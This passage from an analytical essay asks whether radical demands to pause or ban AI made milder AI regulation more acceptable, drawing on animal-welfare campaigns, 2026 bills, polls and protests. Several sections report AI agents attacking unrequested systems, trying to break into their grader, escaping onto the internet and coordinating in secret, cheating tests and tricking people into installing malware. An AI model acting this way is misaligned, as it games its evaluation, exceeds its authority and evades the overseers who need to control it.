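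California voters approved a mild measure, Proposition 2, and passed the stricter Proposition 12 ten years later. The first reform didn't stop them from wanting a stricter one, which is a point against Francione. But California's history is of limited use here because the mild measure passed first, so it doesn't show how a defeat affects later demands.

### Other explanations for the reforms

Moderate groups were prominent in the campaign for California's cage law. The Humane Society led it, and its allies included the ASPCA (another large animal charity) and nearly 500 veterinarians. Voters might have supported the measure because they trusted these groups and veterinarians, without comparing them with abolitionists.

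Information about farms is another likely cause. In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, an article about battery cages increased support for further reforms, though it was not written to persuade. Undercover footage may well have a stronger effect. Videos from inside Swiss farms attracted attention during the 2022 campaign, but the campaign failed.

Footage also makes it harder to separate moderate groups from radical ones. L214 wants to abolish animal farming, but it is best known in France for its videos from farms and slaughterhouses. If those videos persuade people to support a cage ban, L214 has helped a moderate reform through the evidence it collected rather than its demand for abolition. A welfare charity could have had the same effect by releasing the same footage.

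Price may explain why mild demands win more often than bold ones. A cage ban raises the price of some food, whereas closing slaughterhouses threatens the whole meat supply. Rethink Priorities notes that many people vote to ban the kinds of eggs they buy. This suggests that voters will accept a small price increase if everyone has to pay it, and they might do so even in a country with no abolitionists.

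The clearest effects of radical groups in these cases were the loss of Huntingdon's business partners, the repression that followed, and Animal Rising's publicity and recruits. None of these was a welfare reform. Radicals may still have influenced reforms more slowly by changing what moderates ask for, a possibility that *The rhetorical dimensions of radical flank effects* explores. If PETA made the Humane Society bolder, abolitionists would deserve some credit for Proposition 12, even if no voter thought of them.

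## Demands to pause or slow AI, 2023 to 2026

In AI policy the strict demand came first, whereas California's animal advocates won a mild cage law before asking for more. Campaigners called for a pause in March 2023, and by December 2026 members of Congress had written three detailed bills that would regulate the most advanced systems without pausing them. This sequence alone cannot show whether the call for a pause made regulation look reasonable, because AI and the group of people asking for restraint both changed enormously in those years. By the end, that group included the heads of the companies building AI.

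### From a six-month pause to a ban

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter on 22 March 2023. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not want to halt AI research in general, and they proposed milder measures for the longer term, including a specialist regulator, independent audits and legal liability for harm. No leading laboratory paused its training.

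That spring, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI, a campaign group in the Netherlands that wants a pause with no time limit. It calls for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and control them democratically. Activists in the San Francisco area started Stop AI in 2024. The group wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

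Two well-publicised demands followed in the autumn of 2025. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for a worldwide halt. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

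These demands have not become steadily stricter. The 2023 letter would have stopped work already under way, but only for six months. The 2025 statement sets no date for lifting its prohibition, but it would let companies keep training better models that fall short of superintelligence. A demand can also become stricter while its wording stays the same. A halt to work on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected a handful of projects in 2023, but by 2026 it would have stopped work on nearly every leading model.

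Senator Bernie Sanders took the strict demands into Congress. Early in 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to "pause AI development" and warning that lawmakers would step in if they did not, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

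On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. This threshold is much lower than the one in the 2025 statement, and on a generous reading some existing systems might already meet it.

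### Milder proposals from inside the industry

AI companies had been promising conditional pauses for years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025, and each company would decide for itself when the condition was met.

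In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work. Blogshop reported this as a demand, under the headline *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". According to the programmer Simon Willison, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

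On 12 September the heads of four leading companies went further, all within nine hours. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that morning. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The responses appear in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*:

- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right."
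- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details "need working through".

None of these statements calls for a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to having the outside evaluators. Amodei also thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

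Even so, some people thought the company heads were demanding a stop. Two days later the digital rights group Fight for the Future, in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), described them as calling for a "pause". This is a small example of assimilation. A proposal to slow down can't look moderate beside a proposal to stop if people think the two are the same.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also slow AI progress generally and set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over the development of its own successors. Parekh (2026) reports in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the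 speed limit to itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

The outline had little support on either side. In the conservative magazine National Review, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that safety experts thought the outline would still allow dangerous progress.

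### Three bills in December

Within days, Congress had more detailed proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

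The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strictest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended things that affect other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, and only one Republican supports the draft.

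| Date | Proposer | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute letter | Stop training systems above GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 2023 | PauseAI | Halt the most powerful systems by treaty until they are safe and under democratic control |
| 2024 | Stop AI | Ban artificial general intelligence permanently |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Halt development worldwide and monitor advanced chips |
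| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Early 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Build no more AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law |
| July 2026 | 1,324 AI company employees | Develop the tools to slow AI, for possible later use |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a regulator has rules |
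| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Slow the growth of capabilities without halting it |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Legislate for audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits |
| December 2026 | Trahan (FRONTIER Act) | Evaluate models, with power to block dangerous ones |
| December 2026 | Schiff (MONITOR Act) | Require approval before release |
| December 2026 | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (SAFE AI Act) | Set binding standards, with power to limit the growth of capabilities |

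None of these bills had become law by early December. The executive branch had done slightly more. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### What the polls asked

Public opinion is harder to date than letters and bills, because pollsters keep changing the question. The results below all come from American adults.

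| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, in versions that mentioned the open letter | 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Whether they would support a pause on AI research, in more neutral wording and with a neutral answer available | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
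| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Whether AI development should slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Whether they would support a ban on AI smarter than humans | 63% support |
| Gallup, 2025 | Whether to keep rules on AI safety even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% either not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

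Support for a pause was ten points lower in the Rethink Priorities poll than in the highest YouGov result a few weeks earlier. This is more likely because many people have no firm view, and say so when a questionnaire lets them, than because support fell. The Gallup question got the largest majority partly because it asked about rules on safety and data security, which few people oppose, and presented slower development as a side effect.

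The poll results on very advanced AI, 63 per cent in 2023 and 64 per cent in 2025, don't prove that opinion stayed the same, because the first question was about a ban and the second result combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI. Two of the pollsters also have a stake in the subject, since the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation.

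Polls that repeat a question in the same words measure change better. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022, 52 per cent in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

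Public concern about AI jumped only once, between December 2022 and August 2023. The letter calling for a pause appeared in those months, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. Over the next two years, campaigners moved from demanding a six-month pause to demanding a prohibition, while public concern stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that stricter demands steadily alarmed the public. It doesn't show whether those demands made milder laws more acceptable, because people can worry about AI without wanting any particular law. The surveys were also all conducted before the events of summer 2026.

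In the 2023 polls, most people already favoured a pause, so a law on audits was hardly too extreme for the public. This also weakens the claim that radicals made regulation thinkable. Politicians held back, perhaps because they doubted that the support was solid. That doubt would have been reasonable. When Rethink Priorities gave people arguments for and against closing slaughterhouses, support for a ban was about half what earlier polls had found. Support for an AI pause could shrink in the same way once opponents raise jobs or China.

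By late 2026 politicians had newer evidence of voters' views on AI. Hashim and colleagues mention a new poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the view that voters in the November elections had shown they were "unhappy about AI". The elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, though people had many other reasons to vote for them.

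### Why the company heads changed their position

Amodei attributes his change of mind to two developments, neither of them a campaign. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. His June policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described AI as advancing at a lightning pace, but in September he wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

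He gives the pause campaigners no credit. He writes that a pause "made little sense back then", in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. On his account, the campaigners were too early, and their demand came to make more sense as the technology advanced.

The incident can't be the whole explanation, because Hassabis and Amodei had both accepted a coordinated slowdown months before the swarm became public in July. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes Amodei as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down if other countries did too. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz writes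 that he stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down.

AI company leaders were also under pressure from their own employees. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July statement, which he had signed. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee resigned a few days before his essay and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Some of these employees may have picked up their concerns from pause campaigners, but many build the systems and could see the risks for themselves.

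Berkowitz's explanation is the closest to a radical flank effect. He suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and names Sanders's bill as the "more extreme alternative". Companies would then be conceding something mild to escape something worse, as in the earlier example of the blockaded warehouses. This requires a credible threat, and Sanders's bill had little chance of passing soon, since Republicans controlled Congress in September and President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. A tougher Congress after the November elections was a more realistic worry, but the companies would have worried about that even if Sanders had proposed nothing.

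Commercial advantage is another possible motive. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) points out that the largest companies have the lawyers and security teams to cope with complicated rules, which start-ups lack. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

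A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, which leaked in October, supports the sceptics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules. Citigroup and the other banks similarly answered radical pressure by drafting their own standards. The delay to Anthropic's next model is evidence against the sceptics, since losing six weeks hurts a company in a close race. Neither fact settles what the company's leaders believe, and a person can sincerely want a rule that also suits their business.

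### What legislators and moderate groups cite

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI mostly justify it by pointing to what AI systems have done. On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI cited reports of agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls this behaviour a "warning shot". Sanders makes the same argument for a much stricter law. His August letter (Sanders, 2026) opens with companies losing control of their technology, and the announcement of his bill describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and coordinated in secret for nearly two weeks before the company noticed.

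Moderate groups then made demands too. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards, independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts but doesn't mention the campaign for a pause.

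The Future of Life Institute also signed that letter. It had asked for a pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025, and was now asking for audits as well, so it belongs to both the radical flank and the moderate wing. In principle it could benefit from the door-in-the-face technique, but that requires a visible retreat from the larger request, and signing a moderate letter is not the same as dropping the call for a ban.

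I found only one place where legislators credit the pause campaign directly, and it is no help to the theory.

When Sanders's office announced the data centre bill, it quoted the 2023 letter's call for labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", using one strict demand to support another. There would be a radical flank effect only if the sponsors of a milder bill had gained from the strict one.

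The campaign may have influenced moderates even though they haven't acknowledged it. Moderates often gain by keeping their distance from radicals, so a senator who found an audit bill easier to propose because of Sanders would have little reason to say so.

Opposition to data centres has causes other than the campaign to pause AI. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that towns and counties in several states had passed temporary bans since August 2025, and that more than 200 advocacy groups made a joint call in December, all before the federal bill. Many opponents care more about their water supply than about superintelligence. When activists in 50 cities walked out in October to demand a freeze on AI, some of their signs in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). People who have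 never heard of PauseAI may also vote for regulation because they fear losing their jobs.

The clearest change in Congress is on whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden them for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, and Trahan may have had less need to compromise because her party was about to take control of Congress.

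### Which came first

The milder proposals mostly came after the strict ones, but that order would be likely even if neither influenced the other. Suppose an alarming incident prompts one senator to call for a ban and another to write a law on audits. The call for a ban will come first because it needs only a press release, while the audit law needs lawyers, co-sponsors and months of negotiation.

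The mild proposals in September came too close to Sanders's bill for it to be a likely cause. Common Dreams reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which relies on voluntary guidelines, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that a bipartisan safety bill was gaining support in the Senate a week later. Its sponsors had presumably started work before the announcement. Earlier calls for a pause could still have influenced both bills, but so could the incidents in July.

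Moderates also influenced the radicals. Sanders's office used the companies' promises of a conditional pause to argue for a compulsory one. On the day of Amodei's first essay, Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that lawmakers were responding with demands for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Casar answered Amodei's November essay by repeating his own demand: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." In the German experiments on anti-immigration statements, mainstream politicians changed people's views of what was acceptable more than radical politicians did. Similarly, a chief executive who warns that his industry is moving too fast may strengthen the case for a ban more than a campaigner can.

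## Whether radical demands help moderate proposals on AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether calls to pause or ban AI make milder AI laws more acceptable. The best substitute is to check whether the conditions under which radicals helped moderates in other movements also hold for AI.

### Far-reaching demands and mostly lawful protest

Most groups that want to halt AI development make an extreme demand but stay within the law. PauseAI's volunteers, for example, write to legislators, meet their staff and hold marches. In the experiments on animal and climate advocacy, combining an extreme demand with peaceful tactics had a small effect, possibly none, on support for moderates. If people react to AI groups the same way, PauseAI does little to help a group that wants audits.

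Radical demands could have a larger or smaller effect on AI policy than they did in those cases. A bill that lets the government block a new model is a bigger demand than anything the moderate groups in the experiments made, so a proposed ban on superintelligence could do more to make it look mild. But this contrast requires the radical demand to seem clearly more extreme than the moderate one, and most Americans already tell pollsters they would support a pause or a slowdown. Legislators and executives have been much more inclined to treat a pause as extreme, so the contrast may matter more in Congress than in public opinion.

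Some activists have gone further than marching and held hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a member of Stop AI, began one outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Futurism reports that it lasted 30 days. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode. He later helped organise a march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which he called the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

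In August 2026 a San Francisco court sentenced Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, to jail. She and two other members of Stop AI had organised a blockade of OpenAI's entrance, and she had refused to leave when the police broke it up. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026) calls her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. The district attorney welcomed the verdict as "a resounding message rejecting the notion that protesters can endanger public safety".

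On 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, police also arrested demonstrators at the company's headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). AI researchers were among the protesters, according to Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026).

Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), his demands include that Anthropic stop using AI to build better AI, stop training models altogether, and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

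He was still fasting on 2 December, when Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Someone can believe that AI threatens everybody and still think that breaking the law would discredit the warning without stopping companies in several countries. An outsider might therefore be wrong to conclude from the gap that most advocates don't believe their own warnings.

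None of the experiments discussed earlier tested a hunger strike. It harms only the person fasting and doesn't stop anyone getting to work, so it should cause less resentment than a blockade. Some people may admire the commitment, while others may see it as fanaticism.

Association with violence is the greater danger to moderates. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence and had itself alerted the police and the companies. Opponents also cite a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states would enforce a treaty, but "they want to bomb data centres" is easy to repeat, and a senator who hears it may not distinguish moderate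 groups from radical ones.

### Whether people can tell the groups apart

Moderates benefit from contrast with radicals only if people see the two as separate. NPR, the American public radio network, apparently thought its audience needed help telling the factions in the AI debate apart, and published a guide to them, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026). The guide describes "a range of competing voices and ideologies" instead of two opposing sides.

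The groups don't always try to stay separate. More than 40 organisations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. They include PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Common Cause, which signed the September letter asking for audits. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders have also endorsed it.

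In the psychological experiments on contrast, a shared label encouraged people to judge cases together. A legislator who dislikes the idea of a pause might therefore think less of Common Cause after seeing its name beside PauseAI's. The association can also help PauseAI, which looks more respectable beside a teachers' union. An alliance of churches and unions also suggests that worry about AI is common, which could make it safer for others to speak up. The moderates may lose some of the benefit of contrast but gain a stronger signal of public support, and nobody has measured which matters more.

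Names also confuse outsiders, few of whom would guess that PauseAI and PauseAI US have separate leaders and different approaches. Supporters' motives vary too, and one organiser estimates that about half of PauseAI's recruits in Australia care much less about human extinction than about other problems with AI.

In the Austrian climate experiment, a radical group helped moderates only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it. The Future of Life Institute, which has asked for both a ban and audits, has not clearly done so. Its president, Max Tegmark, objected to Kaufmyn's jail sentence. Holdo quotes him contrasting a 69-year-old woman jailed for nonviolent protest with AI chief executives who remain free, although they say their products may cause human extinction. A hostile reader could easily mistake his criticism of the sentence for an endorsement of a blockade.

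Virginia Dignum, a moderate who writes about the governance of AI, keeps much more distance from the radicals. On 12 September 2026 she published an essay in *Thinking in Public* headed "No, AI will not kill us all", in which she warned instead about handing control to companies without holding them accountable. Journalists from at least five countries had just asked her about AI armageddon, so talk of extinction had given her a chance to make her own case, whether or not it made that case look more reasonable. However, she rejects both the radicals' reason for alarm and their remedy. A politician who believed her might support accountability rules but would no longer see them as a way to prevent a catastrophe.

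Opponents of regulation have a reason to treat all these people as one group, because anyone who accepts that view will see an audit law as the first step towards a ban. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, although the company was asking mainly for transparency rules. Other critics describe the companies, research groups and protesters as parts of one manufactured panic funded by the same few donors. Some of the groups do share donors, which makes the claim more believable.

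### Whether a moderate law would end the pressure

In the blockaded warehouses example, the company conceded only if a deal removed enough of the pressure. Some campaigners against superintelligence would have no reason to stop campaigning after Congress passed an audit law. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". An audit would not change that outcome unless it led somebody to stop building the system.

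PauseAI would be easier to satisfy, at least in part. Besides an immediate pause, it wants a "pause button", the ability to halt development later. A law that let a regulator limit how fast models improve would partly provide that ability. PauseAI would presumably then campaign for the regulator to use that power.

Committed radicals supply only part of the pressure on authorities. Suppose nine in ten people who write to a senator about AI would be content with audits and liability rules. Passing those rules would remove most of the pressure on the senator, even if the remaining tenth kept writing. The radicals would also lose allies, which is one reason they might oppose the rules. Authorities therefore have more to gain from a deal when most of a movement's supporters want something modest, whatever its most prominent speakers demand.

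An individual company has less to gain from making concessions. Callender did offer Anthropic a way to end his protest. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them came about. He also demanded a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which would be a much smaller concession than giving up training. But satisfying him would not bind any other protester, and *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Callender planned to target OpenAI next.

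Callender's reasoning is close to the bargaining account of radical flanks. He told Ferreira that having to fast for more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic". Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress in September, yet activists still chose its headquarters for two protests in November. Supporters of the 2025 hunger strike had explained a similar choice by saying many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a protest there would cause more debate inside the company. Choosing Anthropic for that reason may be a sound tactic, but a rival company could conclude that concessions attract protesters.

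### What advocates disagree about

PauseAI wants to build a mass movement of voters who understand the danger of AI. Its organisers argue that AI companies already organise to protect their interests, while the public won't do so without help. They also think that a policy won by persuading one president is fragile, because the next can reverse it overnight. Voters in the movement would support many policies short of a pause, such as an international AI agency, and PauseAI would leave most of the detailed lobbying to specialist organisations. If this works, moderates will gain because people have changed their minds about AI, which is how Overton expected advocates to succeed. PauseAI's case doesn't depend on moderate proposals seeming reasonable by contrast with a pause.

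Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, also thinks the public could have a great effect, probably greater than the AI companies'. He argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet treat it as a priority, and that politicians fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about. One politician's adviser in Australia told a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In an office like that, even a few letters demanding a pause could reveal a concern that voters had shared only with pollsters. The letters would help an audit law if the politician concluded that voters in general were worried, but might hurt it if she concluded that only radicals were.

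In 2023, critics of public campaigning favoured a conditional pause, which would begin when a test showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and surviving there without human help. They argued that researchers would have more advanced models to study during such a pause, and that more people would support it, since few would defend building a system that had just proved dangerous. They expected a mass campaign to drop these details and simply demand a halt.

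The critics also worried that a company under public pressure might do safety work that looks good instead of work that makes its systems safer. In the worst case, public relations and compliance staff would replace safety researchers. Governments could make the same mistake, as when some environmental campaigns led to bans on plastic straws while larger problems remained. The critics accepted that public pressure would get more done, and that moderates could sometimes use the pressure radicals created. But they thought this worked only when the right policy was simple enough for the public to recognise, and they doubted that AI policy was that simple.

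The events of 2026 support part of this argument. In the late September post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that the companies released more powerful models soon after their leaders agreed on the need to slow down. The same leaders had signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023 and then sped up. Those are good reasons to distrust what companies say about slowing down. But they don't show that public pressure made safety research worse, and Anthropic later delayed a model by six weeks.

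Critics feared that a crude demand would crowd out subtler ones. That fear looks weaker now, because the December bills come close to a conditional pause and members of Congress wrote them after more than three years of campaigning for something simpler. The campaign didn't prevent these bills, though it may not have caused them.

Others could also use the support that campaigners build for their own ends. AI companies could set up a body to regulate themselves, get it a role in an international treaty, and then use safety rules to exclude competitors. Some historians think something similar happened with the commission the United States created in 1887 to regulate its railways. PauseAI's organisers acknowledge the danger but argue that a clear, specific demand is harder to divert than general anger at AI.

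Specific demands can also prove embarrassing. PauseAI once suggested on its website that developers should need government approval to train any model above a size such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by recent standards. It also proposed banning models expected to score above 86 per cent on a well-known multiple-choice test unless developers could guarantee their safety. Many models have since passed that mark without causing a disaster. Critics say such proposals, like the 2023 letter, now look like false alarms and make later warnings less believable.

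Defenders reply that the website was out of date and that research on protests has found no sign that flaws like this cause a backlash. They could add that a precaution isn't a mistake just because nothing went wrong, just as fire insurance isn't a mistake in a year without a fire. That argument supports pausing under uncertainty better than it supports choosing 86 per cent. The harm to moderates depends on whether legislators who remember the failed threshold also distrust the people proposing audits.

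In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks many advocates worry too much about getting regulation exactly right. She argues that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that badly designed rules would often just slow AI down. She also disagrees with people who treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god". Her argument is strong against people who mainly fear an excessive slowdown, but weaker against the critics from 2023, who feared rules that would satisfy the public without making AI safer.

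Some people oppose any pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and rising investment. On this view, a pause would probably drive investors away, and restarting would be difficult. The essay treats never building superintelligence as worse than even a moderate risk to humanity's existence. Grace thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people would hardly forget about something so valuable.

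This disagreement also affects moderate proposals. Someone who shares wolajacy's fear that any delay could frighten investors will see little difference between a three-month audit and a ban. But people who oppose any pause are also a flank, opposite PauseAI. A legislator who hears from both may choose audits as the compromise, like the buyers who chose the middle camera.

### Sincere demands and tactical ones

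Some people who call for a ban on superintelligence actually want one, including those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Others care more about how the demand helps other proposals. Some supporters have argued that a pause should be a serious option even if they don't choose it in the end, because discussing it would shift the Overton window.

An advocate who wants a ban but would accept audits as a start can honestly say both, even if she knows the ban has no chance. Admitting that she would accept audits may weaken the effect of her demand, but if audits would satisfy her and she tells a senator that only a ban will do, she is lying.

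Tactical exaggeration also makes sincere demands less informative. Suppose a senator thinks that 30 per cent of AI campaigners privately expect a catastrophe. If they are the only ones who demand a ban, she can infer that anyone demanding one expects a catastrophe. Now suppose half of the other campaigners also demand a ban, as a bargaining position. Then 65 per cent of campaigners demand a ban, and only about 46 per cent of those expect a catastrophe. People who sincerely want a ban therefore have the most to lose when others demand one as a tactic.

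Whether advocates seem trustworthy matters more for AI than for battery cages, because voters can judge a cage from a photograph but can't inspect a superintelligence that nobody has built. A 30-day hunger strike is hard to dismiss as a bargaining position. It is good evidence that the person fasting believes the warning, though not that the warning is correct.

Sincere radicals also find it hard to use the door-in-the-face technique. Someone who has told the public that superintelligence would kill everyone can't easily settle for an audit without seeming to take the warning back. A radical who made the first demand only as a tactic can retreat more easily, but loses credibility if anyone finds out.

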